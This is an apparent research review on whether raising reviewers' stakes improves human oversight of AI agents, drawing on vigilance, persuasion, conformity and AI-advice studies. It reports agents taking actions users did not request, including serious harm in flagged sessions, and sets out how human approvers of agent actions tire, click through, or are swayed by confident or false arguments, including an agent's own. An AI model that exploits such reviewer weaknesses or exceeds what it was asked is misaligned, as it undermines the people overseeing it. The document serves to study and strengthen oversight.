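In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half-hour and then fell more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe the same pattern of an early drop and a later levelling-off in most later research.

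Like the low-prevalence effect, the decline could come from a change of threshold or a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one recent analysis that found both, along with more frequent lapses of attention, but later studies using the same method found that only the threshold change and the lapses were reliable. A larger penalty for misses might influence people who have become reluctant to raise the alarm, but those who have stopped taking in what is on the screen may be unable to respond to it.

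Researchers also disagree about why attention declines. Some think monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention that only rest can restore, in which case money might even make it run out sooner. Others blame boredom. Still others favor the opportunity-cost account, in which people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, and their minds wander because the task comes to seem less worthwhile, not because anything has run out. In one experiment, people's performance and their pupils' response to the task (a sign of mental effort) both declined over two hours but recovered when the experimenters offered a reward, which is hard to explain if their attention had run out.

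Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, tested these accounts by changing how money was at stake. Participants watched photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for each city (nine in ten photographs) but not for mountains (the rest). Each person started with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. They also lost 25 cents at a mountain if they had failed to press for the city just before it, so they couldn't protect their earnings by never pressing.

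Under this scheme, the amount participants could still lose shrank during the session. With a minute left, it was only about $1.80. The other version kept the stakes constant by placing the entire $18 on one mountain with a green border, which participants believed could appear at any moment. It always appeared after ten minutes, and the researchers analysed only the period before it.

Average d′ was higher in both versions than in the group's earlier study, which used the same task without rewards. The two versions affected the decline differently, and the order of the tasks also mattered. Each experiment had 18 participants, who did two sessions each.

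| Money at stake | Session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | First | −0.105 |
| 25 cents per error | First | −0.08 |
| 25 cents per error | Second | −0.07 |
| $18 on one image (Experiment 1b) | First | −0.105 |
| $18 on one image (Experiment 3) | First | −0.03, not statistically significant |
| $18 on one image (three experiments) | Second | −0.01 to +0.02, not statistically significant |

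With small continuous losses, d′ fell by roughly 0.7 or 0.8 over ten minutes, whether or not people had practised. When people faced one large loss instead, those who had practised showed no clear decline in any of the three experiments. Those who hadn't practised declined steeply in one experiment and showed no clear decline in another. Practice alone doesn't explain the difference, because people who had practised still declined when they faced only small losses. Esterman and colleagues conclude that a limited supply of attention can't be the whole explanation, though they think an unfamiliar task may still deplete people's attention in a way that money cannot prevent.

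These experiments are the best evidence that how a reviewer's stakes are arranged can affect how long they stay alert. But there were only a few, with mostly student volunteers, and each session lasted about ten minutes. Participants also knew that the $18 image was coming, whereas a reviewer of AI actions may work for months without seeing a request that could get them fired. The threat may have less effect over time if it never seems to get closer.

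Whether the money is a bonus or a penalty seems to matter less. Massar, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making*, ran three sets of experiments in Singapore. In the first, 30 students did ten-minute sessions in which they pressed a button as soon as a counter began to run. They could either earn ten cents for each response faster than their own unpaid median or start with $8 and lose ten cents for each slower one. In both cases they beat their median about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without any improvement, and their pupils were larger than in unpaid trials. But their responses slowed over the session just as much with money as without it, and a second experiment that mixed gains and losses found the same.

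Losses did affect how much work people chose to take on. Massar and colleagues offered a choice between a short session for less money and a longer one, lasting up to 30 minutes, for more. People were more willing to do the longer session when the short one meant losing money they already had than when it meant earning less. In a third experiment, on memory, the prospect of losses also improved performance, but only at the hardest level. A penalty may therefore do more than an equal bonus to make a reviewer willing to read a long script, while the two have similar effects on attention during routine monitoring.

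Neither experiment closely resembles answering permission prompts. Participants had to respond to the photographs and counters within a second or so, whereas a prompt usually stays on the screen until the user deals with it. A tired user can still take a minute to read a command, but their view of whether it is worth doing may change over a long session.

### Permission prompts from AI agents

Permission prompts are frequent and rarely dangerous. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic publication quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users are clicking through by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence for that, because the reviewer in the worked example approves 96% of requests while considering every one and following the best possible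 rule.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more telling, because their refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to 5% as the session went on. The company's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. Refusals of harmless prompts would help show whether the testers' threshold for refusing had changed or they had become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, an ability measured by d′. If d′ stayed at around 0.8 and only the threshold changed, those refusals should have fallen from about 4% to under 1%. If the threshold stayed the same and d′ dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2, they should have held steady at around 3%. A larger penalty could plausibly reverse a change in threshold, but fewer prompts or a break might do more to reverse a drop in d′.

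Ordinary users, unlike the testers, risk their own work when they approve an action, but they still approve harmful ones. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated checker. The two modes may attract different kinds of users, and an AI model graded the harm, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harm the checker prevents.

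Many users also turn off the prompts. About a quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. Some involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it can authorise anything in the script. A penalty could make users less willing to turn off the prompts, but it wouldn't show them what the script does.

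Users describe approving requests with little care, both from fatigue and to save time. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default, though more probably do so than admit it. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues warn tool-makers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because those approvals may reflect fatigue or haste.

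Deadlines are also stakes, and in the formula they increase the loss from a false rejection, which makes it sensible to approve more. They also give overseers a reason to check less, because every minute spent on a prompt delays the work. If an employer adds a penalty for unsafe approvals but keeps the deadline, the two may largely cancel out.

Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven, although the whole session took about 11 minutes. They also approved 94% of the actions the task required, which implies a d′ of about 1.8. They were plainly reading the prompts, since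 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many of the approvals may show that people didn't mind what the assistant was doing. Participants received a flat $10, and nothing they approved could affect them.

Yan also tried reducing the number of prompts by letting some participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could allow each kind, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time, and they mostly chose "ask". They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about. Yan cautions that the comparison isn't fully random, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people automatically judge each prompt more strictly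 when they see fewer.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, using records of real code reviews. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell by half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

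Yu and colleagues think habituation is the likeliest explanation, since reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers usually have to explain a request for changes and don't have to explain an approval, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose even without habituation. The agents also received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. If the code was improving, reviewers following the formula should have approved more often. The data therefore don't show whether reviewers had learned that danger was rarer or had stopped looking for it.

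Survey results are mixed on whether people review actions more carefully when the consequences could be more serious. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

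Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also less careful, with 70% often approving at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These are correlations in self-reported habits. Developers on safety-critical systems may have other safeguards, or may be more candid about their lapses. Both surveys also focus mainly on consequences, which may be quite different from what a developer personally stands to lose.

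The same survey suggests that careful habits don't carry over from one kind of check to another. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. But those who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, showing reviewers which files a command would delete may reduce the effort of a proper check enough that a modest penalty makes it worthwhile.

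## How personal stakes change the way people weigh arguments

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody tried to change the participant's mind. But reviewers often face pressure to approve, for example from a colleague who wants a release to go out on Friday or an agent that explains why its command is harmless. Psychological research on persuasion suggests that having something at stake can make people either easier or harder to persuade, depending on how good the argument looks.

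### Two routes to persuasion

The best-known account is the elaboration likelihood model, which psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. It describes what makes people more or less likely to "elaborate," or think about the arguments in a message.

To think carefully about a message, a listener needs both a reason and the ability. Personal relevance provides a reason, while time, quiet and some knowledge of the subject provide the ability. Listeners who have both take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They go through the arguments and react to each with thoughts of their own, such as "that would help me too" or "one example proves nothing". They move towards the speaker's position if most of these thoughts are favourable, and stay where they were or move further away if most are unfavourable.

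Listeners who lack the reason or the ability to weigh an argument carefully take the peripheral route. They rely on things that are easy to notice, such as whether the speaker is an expert or seems likeable.

In this model, people think more carefully about issues that affect them personally, and the quality of the arguments then determines whether they are persuaded. Higher stakes should therefore make poor arguments less persuasive, good arguments more persuasive, and the speaker's standing less important. A reviewer with little at stake might approve a release because a famous security firm had endorsed it, while one with a lot at stake should want to know what the firm tested.

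*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested how personal stakes affect persuasion in 145 students at the University of Missouri, who thought they were rating recordings for a campus radio station. Each student listened over headphones to the same man arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

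The researchers varied three things. Half of the students believed the university might introduce changes like this the following year, while the rest believed any change was ten years away. Half believed the recording came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, while the rest believed it came from a class at a local high school. Half heard eight strong arguments, such as that the exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The rest heard eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic job.

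The table shows how much each group agreed with the proposal, in standard deviations above or below the average. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

| Message | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school source | +0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | +0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

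When the exam was a year away, students who heard strong arguments scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average than those who heard weak ones, while the source made a difference of only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, argument quality made a difference of about 0.3 and the source about 0.7. Students with nothing at stake responded fairly well to weak arguments from an expert, but those with something at stake responded badly. Strong arguments from the high-school class persuaded only the students who might have to take the exam.

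Each group had only about 18 students, so some of the most interesting comparisons, such as +0.25 with −0.38, are not statistically significant on their own. The evidence comes from the overall pattern, in which relevance significantly changed the effect of both the arguments and the source. Students who might have to sit the exam seem to have evaluated the arguments more, but they remembered no more of them than the others did, so a quiz on a persuader's message would be a poor test of how critically a reviewer had read it.

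Chaiken (1980) found that students with a personal interest in an issue changed their opinions more after hearing six arguments than after two, however likeable the speaker was. Students without such an interest were swayed by the speaker's likeability but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that noticing a long list of arguments takes no thought, so the number of arguments could itself be a surface cue. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann used magazine advertisements that featured either sports stars or ordinary people. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students with a greater interest in the product, and the endorser had more effect on the rest.

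Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubt that there are two routes to persuasion. They argue that a speaker's credentials and arguments are both just evidence. In most experiments the credentials took up a line and the arguments took up a page, so people who weren't trying hard relied on the credentials. If they are right, higher stakes make people work through whatever evidence is long or difficult, including evidence about the speaker. A reviewer with a lot to lose might then give more weight to a detailed account of a supplier's record.

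### Outcomes, values and impressions

Johnson and Eagly (1989) pooled 38 studies in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* and concluded that psychologists had been using "involvement" for three different things. Outcome-relevant involvement means the issue affects something people want to get or avoid, as an exam does for students. Value-relevant involvement means it touches their lasting values, as abortion does for many people. Impression-relevant involvement means they expect others to judge them by the opinion they give.

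Money and liability are closest to the first kind, and reputation to the third. An employer can't easily give reviewers values, though some may feel that refusing unsafe work is part of who they are.

The table shows how much more (or less) people with high involvement agreed with a message than people with low involvement, in standard deviations.

| What was at stake | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
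|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Values | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Impression on others | −0.17, not statistically significant | −0.17, not statistically significant |

People whose values were at stake resisted even good arguments, though not as much as bad ones. A reviewer with such a stake would make fewer unsafe approvals when someone was trying to persuade them, but would also be harder to reassure about a safe request. People who cared about the impression they made changed their minds slightly less, whatever the quality of the arguments, perhaps because a moderate position is easy to defend to an audience whose views they don't know. This last finding comes from only five studies, and a reviewer who must either approve or refuse can't take a moderate position.

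The results for outcomes match the elaboration likelihood model, but they depend heavily on who ran the experiments. Johnson and Eagly separated the studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others linked to Ohio State University from the rest. In the Ohio State group's experiments, having an outcome at stake raised agreement with strong arguments by 0.56 and lowered agreement with weak ones by 0.58. In other researchers' experiments, it raised agreement with strong arguments by 0.14 and with weak ones by 0.01, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. Johnson and Eagly could not explain the gap, but they suggested that the Ohio State group might have made the issue feel more relevant to participants or might have been less willing to publish weak results.

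An employer who raises reviewers' stakes would hope to make them more resistant to weak arguments, but that resistance is the less reliable half of the finding. Johnson and Eagly offer one reason it might often fail to appear. A careful listener who finds an argument weak has learned little about whether its conclusion is true, and may wait for better information. A reviewer who did the same would postpone the decision or ask for more tests, and an experiment that measures only opinions could miss this.

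Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that psychologists could explain these results without distinguishing between kinds of involvement. They argued that personal relevance of any kind makes people think more, and that people who hold strong views on a subject and know a lot about it may think in a biased way. Johnson and Eagly's data are compatible with this explanation, because the studies of values mostly used familiar social issues, while the studies of outcomes mostly used unfamiliar questions of university policy. So it is unclear whether people resisted because of the type of stake or because the topic was familiar.

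*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports two experiments that gave some support to the idea that outcome stakes lead to even-handed thinking only when people know little about the topic. That would be a problem for anyone hiring experienced reviewers, who need their knowledge to spot a bad argument but could also use it to defend an opinion they already hold.

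Outcome stakes may also prompt people to look for information outside the message. Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, surveyed 283 students about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste. Students who saw a topic as affecting their own goals were more likely to report seeking information about it, and this link was stronger than for the other two kinds of involvement. These are correlations between survey answers, but the possibility matters because a reviewer who looks for evidence the persuader didn't supply is much better placed to judge the case than one who only reads it closely.

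The stakes in these experiments also differ from a reviewer's. Of the 20 studies of outcomes, 16 used university issues, and 11 of those used the same proposal for a comprehensive exam. Students might have to sit the exam, but they lost nothing by forming a mistaken opinion of it. A reviewer who would lose a bonus or face a penalty for being wrong should have a stronger reason to think carefully. The experiments are better evidence on how relevance directs people's attention than on how much a fine would change their decisions.

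### Arguments that only look strong

Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments by testing a pool of arguments on people and keeping those that provoked mostly favourable thoughts, so an argument could count as strong without being true. The students could not check whether exams had raised test scores elsewhere, and the figures persuaded them by sounding like good evidence.

A false argument that most people find convincing therefore counts as strong, and the model predicts that higher stakes will make it more persuasive. Suppose a team wants to release an AI model and reports that it refused all 2,000 harmful requests in a test. A reviewer with nothing at stake may skip the report and go by the team's reputation. A reviewer with a bonus at stake reads the report and finds the result reassuring because 2,000 seems like a lot of requests. The report looks weak only to someone who knows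 that attackers disguise their requests and notices that the test included no disguised ones. If the second reviewer doesn't know that attackers do this, reading the report carefully makes them more likely to approve the release.

In an experiment on eyewitness identification, higher stakes made people more likely to follow others' wrong answers in some conditions and less likely in others. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, showed participants a picture of a culprit and asked them to pick him out of a line-up. On some trials, two people secretly working for the researchers gave the same wrong answer. Some participants thought they were helping with a pilot study of little importance, while others thought the results mattered and could win $20 for accuracy. The researchers also made the task easy or hard by varying how long participants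 could look at the pictures. The table shows how often participants gave the same wrong answer as the other two people.

| Task | Low importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 16% |
| Hard | 35% | 51% |

Higher stakes halved conformity when people could see the right answer and raised it by nearly half when they couldn't. Two kinds of social influence probably explain these opposite effects. BCcampus' textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* distinguishes normative influence, in which people go along with others to be accepted, from informational influence, in which they go along because they think the others know something. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, men had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, which people almost never got wrong when alone. After hearing a group give the same wrong answer, they agreed with it 37% of the time. Most of them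 presumably knew the answer was wrong but didn't want to stand out.

A prize for accuracy weakens normative influence because it gives people a reason to put up with the embarrassment of disagreeing. But it makes someone who barely saw the culprit's face more likely to go along with two other witnesses who agree, because their agreement is the best evidence available and a person who badly wants to be right has more reason to use it. Relying on them would usually be sensible, but it failed here because they gave wrong answers on purpose.

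A penalty for unsafe approvals could make some reviewers more independent and others less so. Suppose two colleagues have already approved a script that deletes the wrong folder. A reviewer who can read the script and sees the error should be more willing to contradict them if there is a penalty, while one who can't follow the script may rely on them more. However, Baron and colleagues' confederates only gave answers, and a persuader who also gave reasons might influence even the reviewer who can read the script.

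### Falsehoods that carry a label

*The Achilles' heel of the truth bias* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that money can reduce the influence of false statements. The truth bias is a tendency to treat what people say as true, and it can affect judgement even when listeners know a statement is false.

In the first experiment, 72 volunteers in Belgium listened to reports of two armed robberies. Each report contained 27 true statements and seven false ones. A man and a woman read the statements, and the researchers told participants in advance which of them would read the false ones. The true facts of the two crimes were about equally serious. In one report the false statements made the robber look worse, for example by adding violence, and in the other they made him look better. Participants then proposed a prison term for each robber and rated how dangerous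 he was, how likely he was to reoffend and how severe his sentence should be. Participants who ignored the false statements should have judged the two robbers about equally harshly.

Participants offered only the €5 fee judged a robber 0.74 points more harshly when false information made him look worse, on scales with a maximum of 7 or 10. Those who could earn another €5 per report for a fair sentence showed almost no difference (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.40). Participants offered the bonus took no longer to respond, so it doesn't seem to have worked by making them deliberate more.

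The sample was small. Pantazi and colleagues chose its size by assuming that the bonus would have as large an effect as incentives had in one of the experiments by Hogarth and colleagues, and they now think this was too optimistic. In a memory test, the bonus also seemed to reduce participants' tendency to remember false statements as true, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

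The second experiment was larger, with 284 people online, and had equal numbers of true and false statements. It also varied when people learned about the bonus and what it was for. The fee was €3, and the bonus was another €3 per report. Some memory figures in the table are approximate because they come from the group differences that Pantazi and colleagues report.

| Bonus | Effect of false statements on judgement (points) | False statements remembered as true | True statements remembered as false |
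|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 30% | 14% |
| For a fair sentence, announced before the reports | 0.47 | 19% | 18% |
| For remembering what was true, announced before the reports | 0.84 | 24% | 17% |
| For a fair sentence, announced after the reports | 1.25 | 30% | 19% |

When people learned of the bonus for a fair sentence before they heard the reports, it cut the effect of the false statements by more than half but did not remove it. When they learned of it afterward, it didn't help at all, apparently because the false details had already shaped their view of the robber and they couldn't undo that. Similarly, a company that reminds reviewers of their liability only on the final approval form, after weeks of presentations from the team that wants to launch, may be doing so too late.

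In the memory test, people who had the early bonus were about 11 percentage points less likely to remember a false statement as true, but about nine points more likely to think they had never heard it. The share they correctly remembered as false therefore rose by only about two points. They may simply have paid less attention to the speaker they knew to be lying. They also seem to have mistaken slightly more true statements for false ones, so some of the improvement may have come from being less willing to believe statements in general.

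Ignoring one speaker works well when people have been told beforehand that everything that speaker says is false. A persuader who wants an unsafe approval will mix accurate claims with false ones and won't label either. The experiment therefore shows that stakes can help people use a warning they already have, but it doesn't test whether stakes help them work out which claims to distrust without one. Pantazi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which another kind of pressure, making people accountable for their judgements, failed to reduce the bias.

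### Repeated claims, news and lies

Paying people for correct judgements has much less effect without labels. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) showed people a mix of true and false statements, then later paid them for correctly judging those statements and some new ones. People took longer when money was at stake, but repetition influenced them just as much and they were no more accurate. According to Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), other researchers have found the effect even when statements contradict what people know and when people have been told that the information is false.

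The psychologist Nadia Brashier also found that payment made no difference. In Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth is not a sure bet to accuracy, study finds* (2021), she adds that people with a more analytic style of thinking responded no better to the money than others. Her earlier work found that having people rate the truth of each statement, as a fact-checker would, did help, but only when they already knew something about the subject. A team that tells a reviewer at every meeting that its model is safe may therefore benefit from the repetition, however much the reviewer stands to lose.

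Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true or false. Paying participants for correct answers made them more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Most of the gain came from participants accepting more true headlines that favoured the other party, and much less came from rejecting false ones. If reviewers responded the same way, paying them for correct decisions would lead to fewer false rejections but little change in unsafe approvals.

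The participants apparently knew enough to recognise many of the true headlines but didn't want to admit they were true. Money can correct this kind of error because it gives people a reason to set a preference aside. It could help a reviewer who distrusts one particular team and refuses its requests too readily. Rathje and colleagues also found that people became less accurate when paid to pick out headlines their political allies would like. A reviewer whose standing depends on pleasing the product team has a similar incentive.

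Motivation seems to help even less in telling whether a speaker is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which implies a d′ of only about 0.2. *Detecting Deception and Judge's Involvement* (Forrest and Feldman, 2000) found that people who were less involved in the task did better at it. One possible reason, based on the elaboration likelihood model, is that involved judges concentrate on what the speaker says, and liars can control their words more easily than their manner. Porter and colleagues (2007) likewise found that highly motivated judges were less accurate than others. These were laboratory tests in which judges could seldom check a claim, whereas a reviewer can often run the script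 in a safe copy of the system or look up the test results.

Higher stakes are most likely to protect reviewers who can check an argument themselves and who know what they stand to lose before hearing the argument. For a reviewer who cannot check, a larger penalty may only make a detailed false argument or a colleague's confident approval more appealing.

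## Whether stakes stop people from following wrong AI advice

An AI's recommendation can appeal to an unsure reviewer much as a colleague's approval does, for example when a monitor marks a request as safe or an agent reports that it has tested its own script. Several groups of researchers have varied how much money people could gain or lose while an AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Higher stakes made people follow the wrong advice less in some of these experiments and more in others. In most of them the AI gave an answer without arguing for it, so they tested overreliance more than persuasion.

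The results disagree partly because people have two reasons to follow an AI. Doing so saves effort, and the AI may be right more often than they are. Higher stakes weaken the first reason but strengthen the second.

### When following the AI pays

Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions is right 60% of the time alone, while an AI adviser is right 80% of the time. The person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Over 100 questions, they will get about 60 right by ignoring the AI and 80 by always following it. At ten cents per right answer, following the AI earns them an extra $2, and they may prefer to work things out for themselves, out of pride or interest. At $10 per right answer, it earns them an extra $200, and few people would give up that much to decide for themselves.

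Someone who switches to following the AI also takes on all of its mistakes. If their own errors are unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right on 12 of the 20 questions it gets wrong when working alone. By following it, they get all 20 wrong, so overreliance on those questions rises from 40% to 100%, even though their total errors fall from 40 to 20. An experiment that measured only overreliance would make a sensible response to higher pay look like a failure.

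Knowing when to disagree with an AI that is right 80% of the time improves a person's score only slightly. The person should overrule the AI only on questions where they would be more than 80% sure without it. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, they are 90% sure on a quarter and guessing on the rest, which makes them right 60% of the time overall. If they trust themselves on that quarter, they avoid four or five of the AI's 20 errors and add two of their own, so their score rises from 80 to between 82 and 83.

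Being able to check the AI's answers makes a bigger difference. A check that catches half of the AI's errors, and never flags a right answer as wrong, would raise the person's score from 80 to 90. That improvement would earn them an extra cent per question when a right answer pays ten cents, and an extra dollar when it pays $10. If the check takes a minute, the person will probably do it only at the higher rate, and will then follow half as many wrong answers.

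Higher stakes should therefore increase overreliance when the AI is better than the person and its errors are hard to spot, and reduce it when people can check the advice or suspect that they know better.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five studies that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online and a language model that got the questions wrong almost every time. Some newer models got most of the questions right, so the studies show how people treat wrong answers, not how often AI gives them. Each person got six questions and could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

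In the first two studies, nothing depended on the answers. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one study and 44% in the other, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

In the next three studies, half of the participants had money at stake. These participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. They read this rule once, at the start, in Study 2 and saw a reminder with every question in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 4, the AI's answer also appeared automatically.

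| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People were warier of the AI when money was at stake. In Study 3, they asked for its answer on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27 without money at stake. The drop was smaller in Study 2. In Study 4, everyone saw the AI's answer, but people got twice as many questions right when money was at stake, so they must have overruled the AI more often.

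These studies included people without AI at both levels of stakes, which makes it possible to separate resistance to bad advice from better judgement in general. In Study 3, having the AI lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when no money was at stake and by 11 when it was. In Study 4, the loss fell from 20 points to 13. Money therefore removed about a third of the loss in each study. It did not improve accuracy among people without AI in those two studies, so the gain seems to have come from resisting the AI and not from remembering films better. However, some people may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. In Study 2, the loss barely changed, perhaps because people had forgotten the payment rule.

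With money at stake in Study 3, most of the harm from wrong AI advice remained. People who had the AI answered about 76% of the questions wrong, compared with 32% for people without it. At ten cents an answer, having the AI cost the average person about 33 cents, in a study whose basic pay was 30 pence.

Money also did little to make people say "I don't know" more often. It raised the rate by a few percentage points both with and without AI, or by almost nothing in Study 2. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted an increase that would be smaller for people with AI. People with AI and money at stake still declined to answer far less often than people who had neither.

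The confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest a reason. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure. People with money at stake rated their confidence at 38 out of 100 on average without the AI and at 74 with it. If they meant these ratings as rough percentages, those with the AI would have thought it worthwhile to answer nearly everything. They overestimated how much they knew, and money did not significantly lower their confidence.

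A heavier penalty for wrong answers might still have made people decline to answer. If a wrong answer cost a dollar and a right one earned ten cents, people would have to be 91% sure before it was worth answering. A reviewer who could lose their job over one unsafe approval also has more to lose than to gain, but all three studies made the gain and the loss equal. Marcoccia and colleagues also say that larger or reputational stakes might have had more effect than a few cents.

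### Puzzles with pay and feedback

People can check the answer to a logic puzzle by reasoning, which they can seldom do for a question about the colour of a uniform. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the Nairobi students also took. Its puzzles have tempting wrong answers. Participants could open a chat with an AI that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

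The third study, with 450 people, tested whether pay and feedback would make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The control group got no bonus or feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the AI, at a random point in the session.

| | Control | Pay and feedback |
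|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right advice rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |

The last two rows cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat. People with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the control group and rejected right advice less often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the AI. Counting each rejection of wrong advice as a correct detection gives a d′ of about 0.3 for the control group, which could hardly tell good advice from bad, and about 1.2 for the group with pay and feedback.

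It is less clear that these people had become harder to mislead. They were also much better at the puzzle they solved alone, and people who can solve more puzzles will recognise more wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 30.7% in the control group and from 64.2% to 45.5% in the group with pay and feedback. Each group lost 28% to 29% of the right answers it would otherwise have given. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the AI, but it gives no sign that bad advice did proportionately less damage when stakes were higher.

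The study also cannot show how much of the improvement came from money, because the same people received both the bonus and feedback. People told their answer was wrong learn that the AI makes mistakes, and may also learn to distrust the obvious answer to these puzzles. In Nairobi, a bonus worth a month's income, without feedback, raised accuracy on similar puzzles by about 10 percentage points compared with standard pay. In the AI study, 20 cents, a lottery entry and feedback raised it by about 22 points compared with no bonus. The participants and puzzles differed, but feedback probably accounts for much of the 22-point gain.

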